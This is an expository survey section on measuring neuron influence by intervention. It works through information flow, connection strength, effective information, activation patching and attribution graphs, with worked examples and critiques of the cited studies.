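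## Measuring influence by perturbing neurons

Researchers can test a neuron's influence by removing it, setting it to chosen values, or giving it the value it had for another input. They can also replace a whole layer's activations with noise. These interventions can distinguish networks whose recorded activations are identical, which no measure of dependence can do. But the result depends on the replacement values, and a network's response to unnatural values may have little to do with how it handles real inputs.

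### Networks with identical recordings

Suppose hidden neurons 1 and 2 both copy the same fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the output always equals the flip. At least four different ways of computing the output from the two hidden neurons would produce these values.

| What the output computes | Mutual information of either neuron with the output | Flow from neuron 1 | Flow from neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
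| Neuron 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Neuron 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The average of both | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| $\max(0, \text{neuron 1} + \text{neuron 2} - 1)$ | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |

Anything we calculate from the recordings must be the same in all four rows. Conditional mutual information doesn't help, because it is zero for both neurons in every row.

The last two columns use a measure from *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006). It is written in Judea Pearl's notation, where $P(y \mid do(x))$ is the probability of $y$ after we force a neuron to the value $x$. $P(y \mid x)$ is instead the probability of $y$ among the inputs for which the neuron happens to equal $x$. Picking inputs for which neuron 1 is on also picks inputs for which neuron 2 is on, so we can't tell which of them affects the output. Forcing neuron 1 on avoids this problem because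 it leaves neuron 2 as it was.

The information flow from $X$ to $Y$ is

$$I(X \to Y) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_y P(y \mid do(x)) \log \frac{P(y \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid do(x'))}.$$

This is the mutual information we would measure if we drew the neuron's value from its usual distribution but independently of the input. It includes every route from $X$ to $Y$. To isolate the direct effect, we also hold the other neurons at fixed values and average over the values they usually take, as in the table. In the last row, the output is always 0 if we hold neuron 2 at 0, and copies neuron 1 if we hold neuron 2 at 1, so the average is 0.5 bits. An unused neuron has no flow to the output, however strongly it correlates with a neuron that the output does use.

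Ay and Polani compare their method to tracking a river by adding dye to it, but information flows along separate routes don't add up the way water flows do. Suppose the output instead indicates whether neurons 1 and 2 differ. They never do, so the coin has no effect on the output. But if we hold neuron 2 fixed, 1 bit flows from the coin to the output through neuron 1, so blocking one route has increased the total flow. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (2020) adds that this measure does not generally have a chain rule, and derives an alternative that does.

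### Cutting a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, intervene on connections instead of neurons. They imagine cutting the wire from $X$ to $Y$ and feeding the open end with random values from $X$'s usual distribution. The strength of the connection is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original distribution and the one after cutting. If $Z$ stands for all the other inputs to $Y$, this is

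$$C_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\log\frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(y \mid x',z)}.$$

In a neural network, we can simulate the cut by shuffling one neuron's recorded activations across inputs and recomputing the next neuron.

The two measures can disagree. Suppose $Z$ is a fair coin, $X$ is always equal to $Z$, and $Y$ is 1 if $X$ and $Z$ differ and 0 otherwise, so $Y$ is always 0. If we set $X$ by hand, $Z$ is still a fair coin, so $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever value we choose, and the flow is 0 bits. Holding $Z$ fixed also gives 0 bits, because $X$ then has only one possible value. But if we cut the connection from $X$ to $Y$, $Y$ becomes random, and the connection's strength is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues consider 1 bit the right answer, because $Y$ could not always be 0 without that connection.

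This example needs a shortcut from $Z$ to $Y$ that skips a layer. In an ordinary feedforward network, neurons in the same layer don't affect each other, and the two measures of a direct connection differ only in how they weight combinations of activations. Janzing's measure uses the combinations that occur in the data, while Ay and Polani's treats the neuron as independent of the rest of its layer. The difference can still be large. If the coin in the last row of the table above lands on 1 only 10% of the time, each connection has a strength of 0.33 bits but a flow of 0.05 bits.

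For a neuron that computes a weighted sum, both measures avoid the errors that correlated inputs caused for mutual information. If an input has variance 1 and weight $w$, and the neuron adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\beta$, both equal

$$\tfrac12\log_2\Big(1 + \frac{w^2}{\beta^2}\Big).$$

The other weights and the correlations between inputs don't matter. With $\beta = 0.1$, a weight of 2 gives 4.32 bits and a weight of 1 gives 3.33 bits. Without noise, both values are infinite, so intervening still requires choosing a resolution.

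Cutting connections one at a time has the same problem with redundancy as removing single neurons. Janzing and colleagues describe an output that takes a majority vote of several copies of a fair coin flip. With three copies, cutting any one connection doesn't change the output, so each connection has a strength of zero, but the three together have a strength of 1 bit.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) recommends pairing each causal measure with an easily interpreted question. For Ay and Polani, the question is roughly how much control we would gain over a later neuron by setting an earlier one. For Janzing and colleagues, it is how much would change if a connection carried the value from a random input. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) distinguishes between information a node inherits and information it generates. Hidden neurons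 in a deterministic network generate none, so all the credit would go to the inputs.

### Effective information

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, replace all the activations in a layer at once. Their measure is effective information, which Tononi and Sporns introduced in 2003 for complex systems in general. The calculation has four steps:

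1. Divide the range of the activation function into equal bins. For a sigmoid, the range is 0 to 1.
2. Set every neuron in the layer to a random value drawn uniformly from that range, independently of the others.
3. Compute the activations of the next layer and bin both layers.
4. Repeat many times, count the combinations, and calculate the mutual information between the two layers.

In symbols, for layers $L_1$ and $L_2$,

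$$EI = I(L_1;L_2) \;\big|\; do(L_1 = \text{uniform noise}).$$

The method uses no dataset, so the result depends only on the network and the bins. The noise sets each neuron independently, so the neurons have no common cause, and any mutual information must come from the connections.

For a single connection without a bias, effective information rises with the weight and then falls. Mattsson and colleagues put the peak at a weight of $e$ (about 2.72) for sigmoid, $\coth 1$ (about 1.31) for tanh and 1 for ReLU. A sigmoid connection with a weight of 50, for example, produces an output above 0.99 for 91% of inputs, so little can be inferred about the input from the output. They conclude that the largest weights are not necessarily the most important.

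This conclusion makes sense for sigmoid and tanh, which flatten out at large totals. ReLU doesn't, so the fall in its measured information after the peak must come from the bins. With a weight of 2, the output is twice the input and still determines it exactly. But if there are eight bins between 0 and 1 and all larger outputs go into the top bin, the measured value falls from 3 bits at a weight of 1 to 1.7 bits at a weight of 2. Wider bins that covered the full range of outputs would remove most of this loss.

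In the journal version, the researchers argue that effective information converges with enough bins, and they see this as contradicting Amjad and Geiger's result about infinite mutual information. Their evidence on bins doesn't support this. They summed pairwise values in a layer with 30 inputs and 30 outputs, where each value is finite because the other 29 inputs act as noise. For a single ReLU connection with a weight of 1, effective information is 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64, and it keeps growing with the number of bins.

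### Sensitivity and degeneracy

Mattsson and colleagues split effective information into two parts, sensitivity and degeneracy. To compute sensitivity, they measure each connection separately, feeding noise into one neuron while setting the others in its layer to zero, and add up the results. Degeneracy is sensitivity minus effective information. They interpret degeneracy as information lost because connections overlap.

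They also compare effective information with the sum of all pairwise values when the whole layer is noisy. The difference, which they call feedforward integrated information, is meant to capture joint effects. The next table shows these measures, in bits, for a layer of two neurons, $A$ and $B$, that can each be 0 or 1.

| What the next layer computes | Sensitivity | Effective information | Degeneracy | Joint effects |
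|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A + 2B$ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $A + B$ | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $A$, in two separate neurons | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| $\max(0, A + B - 1)$ | 0 | 0.811 | −0.811 | 0.189 |

In the second row, a total of 1 doesn't show which neuron was on, so half a bit is lost. In the third, sensitivity counts the same bit twice. In the last row, degeneracy is negative, which doesn't fit its interpretation as a loss. The output there is on only when both neurons are on, so setting either one to zero hides the other's effect. If we set the other neuron to 1 instead, sensitivity becomes 2 bits and degeneracy 1.189 bits, so both values depend on an arbitrary choice of background.

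The researchers plot each layer's sensitivity against its degeneracy on what they call the causal plane, where the layer is a point that moves during training. Effective information is zero on the diagonal, where sensitivity and degeneracy are equal, and stays constant along any line parallel to it. Both quantities can therefore change a lot during training without changing the layer's effective information.

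### The Iris and digit networks

Mattsson and colleagues followed these values while training small sigmoid networks without biases.

| | Iris | Reduced MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 4–5–5–3 | 25–6–6–5 |
| Inputs | Four flower measurements | Images of digits 0 to 4, shrunk to 5 × 5 pixels |
| Training | 4,000 epochs | 500 epochs |
| Runs | 3 | 3 |

Each value is based on 10 million noise samples. Effective information changed most when the loss was falling fastest and was mostly flat once the networks began to overfit. Tanh and ReLU networks showed broadly similar changes.

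In the causal plane, the layers of the digit networks moved further and ended up more different from each other than those of the Iris networks. Many layers first gained sensitivity and later degeneracy. The digit networks also developed larger joint effects. The researchers suggest that layers differentiate to match the difficulty of the task, and that this may help networks generalise.

The match with the loss is weak evidence that effective information captures something about learning. Weights generally change fastest when the loss falls fastest, so almost any quantity calculated from the weights would show the same pattern. A useful control would compare effective information with the size of the weight changes. The comparison between tasks is also limited because the digit networks had more inputs and outputs as well as a harder task.

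In another test, Mattsson and colleagues gave the digit network either one hidden layer or five. All versions were about equally accurate. The single hidden layer moved a lot in the causal plane, while all five layers of the deeper network moved very little. They take this as a sign that redundant layers contribute nothing to effective information during training. This could be an easy way to find layers to remove, but they did not test it by removing layers from the trained network.

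The values for the first layer of the digit networks are also doubtful. With eight bins per neuron, 25 inputs have about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible patterns, so 10 million samples would almost never include the same pattern twice. Even two bins would give 34 million patterns. Without repeated patterns, the estimate equals the entropy of the binned outputs. This value is too high, but it can look stable as the sample grows. The researchers showed convergence only for layers up to six neurons wide and warned that wider layers might need many more samples.

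### The case for and against uniform noise

Uniform noise produces combinations of activations that never occur with real inputs. Suppose a sigmoid neuron sums the outputs of 100 sigmoid neurons with weights of 1 and a bias of −5, and each real image turns between three and seven of them fully on and the rest off. The neuron's total input, including the bias, varies between −2 and 2, and its output between 0.12 and 0.88. With uniform noise, the total is around 45, give or take 3, and the output is always almost exactly 1. The neuron therefore has practically no effective information, even though its output varies across real images.

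Mattsson and colleagues defend the noise by arguing that a network's ability to generalise can't depend on one dataset. The network also has to handle inputs that nobody has collected yet, so they want a measure that stays the same across datasets. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges criticism of the uniform distribution but still recommends treating all states equally. He gives the example of a component that copies its own previous state. If the component always happens to be 1, observation alone can't show that its earlier state was necessary for its present one, because nobody has seen what happens when it starts at 0.

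That is a good argument for testing values outside the data, but not for making every combination equally likely. A layer's response to new photographs will usually be much closer to its response to old ones than to random noise. Using a uniform distribution is also a choice of data, and for ReLU, which has no upper limit, it requires choosing where the range ends.

Janzing and colleagues distinguish factual influence, which depends on how a neuron normally varies, from potential influence, which includes values that rarely or never occur. They prefer factual influence because rare values are hard to study with limited data. That reason is weaker for artificial networks, where we can set a neuron to any value. A better reason is that most people who ask which neurons matter want to know about the inputs the network will actually receive. Effective information is more useful for comparing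 what different sets of weights could transmit. Shuffling each neuron's recorded activations would be a reasonable compromise because it keeps every neuron within its normal range, although it still breaks the correlations between neurons.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity with activity from another run. In its simplest form, we run the network on one input and save a neuron's activation, then run it on a second input and replace that neuron's activation with the saved value. Any change in the answer must come from that neuron, because everything else about the second run started out the same. Patching gives the correct result for the unused neuron. It can also reveal the influence of the gate that carried no information about the message, since opening the gate lets the message through.

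Patching measures something narrower than mutual information does. It tests whether the network's output for one input would change if a neuron had the value it takes for another input. The result therefore depends on which inputs are chosen. If the neuron has the same value for both, patching it has no effect, even if the neuron is essential.

The basic method needs a separate run for each neuron and each pair of inputs. With 10,000 neurons and 1,000 input pairs, that is 10 million runs, while recording every activation for 1,000 inputs takes 1,000 runs. Testing every pair of neurons to find those that compensate for each other would take 50 billion runs. A common shortcut uses the slope of the output to estimate every neuron's effect at once, but the estimate can be inaccurate when a patch is large enough to move a neuron onto a flat part of its activation function.

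Patching can also create unnatural activations, even though each value comes from a real input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves that exhaustive patching of single neurons will create them for most shapes that a class's activations can form. For example, if the activations of two neurons fill a circle, combining one value from each of two inputs can produce a point 41% further from the centre than any natural one. In tests on trained models, three common intervention methods all shifted activations away from their natural distribution.

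Such shifts can be harmless if they don't affect later layers, but Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which they are harmful. The network computes a score from three ReLU neurons and assigns an input to class A if the score is positive. The researchers try to make the network classify class B inputs as class A by adding the average difference between the two classes to the activations in the preceding layer.

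| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second type | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both types | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first type, after patching | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second type, after patching | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch seems to work for both types, but for the first type it works only through neuron 3, which is inactive for every natural input. Someone who looked only at the score would wrongly conclude that the network uses the added direction to recognise class A. Calculating mutual information from natural inputs would prevent this mistake, because a neuron that is always inactive has zero mutual information with any other neuron.

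A patch can also have an effect only in some contexts. In an extended version of the same network, the patched input is still classified as A when a separate context value is low, but it switches to a third class once that value passes 0.75. Without the patch, the switch would not happen below 1. Ruling out such effects would require testing every context, which isn't feasible. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a training penalty to a method that learns which directions to patch. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty kept patched activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They caution that smaller shifts lower the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it.

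*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that score another model's answers), automatically checks for unusual patched activations. It fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's normal activations and flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance (distance from the mean, adjusted for the usual spread) is above 2. It then labels the flagged shift "harmless" if the patch's effect is less than 10% of the original difference in scores, and "pernicious" otherwise.

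The warning is useful, but the default threshold suits only single neurons. About 5% of normal values for one Gaussian neuron would exceed it, compared with about 95% of normal activations for a ten-dimensional component, because the distance grows with the number of dimensions. The labels are also unreliable for the context-dependent effects that Grant and colleagues describe, since those effects can be close to zero in the contexts tested.

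### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, are the closest current equivalent to a map of information flow. They trace how a language model arrives at its answer to one prompt. The researchers train a replacement for the model's MLP layers from sparse features, which are easier to interpret than the original neurons. They hold the attention patterns fixed for that prompt, so that each feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activation multiplied by a fixed weight. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input, including those from separate nodes that represent whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

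These edges have a sign, unlike mutual information, so opposite effects can cancel. In the earlier network that subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1 + x_2$, when both inputs are 1, the graph of contributions has one path from $x_2$ with value 1 and another with value −1. They add up to zero, which is the correct total.

This precision applies to the replacement, but not necessarily to the original model. In the 2025 work, the replacement on its own predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph covers a single prompt, and because the attention patterns are fixed, it doesn't show why the model attended to one word and not another. Training the replacement also takes a lot of computation, which recording activations avoids, although the same replacement can be reused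 for many prompts.

A graph is therefore an untested hypothesis about the original model. Barez and colleagues treat causal verification separately from circuit discovery. Researchers usually test a graph by changing a feature in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as predicted. This again raises the problem of unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues note that some of these experiments multiplied feature values by as much as 15, so a successful prediction may partly reflect how the model behaves far outside its normal range.
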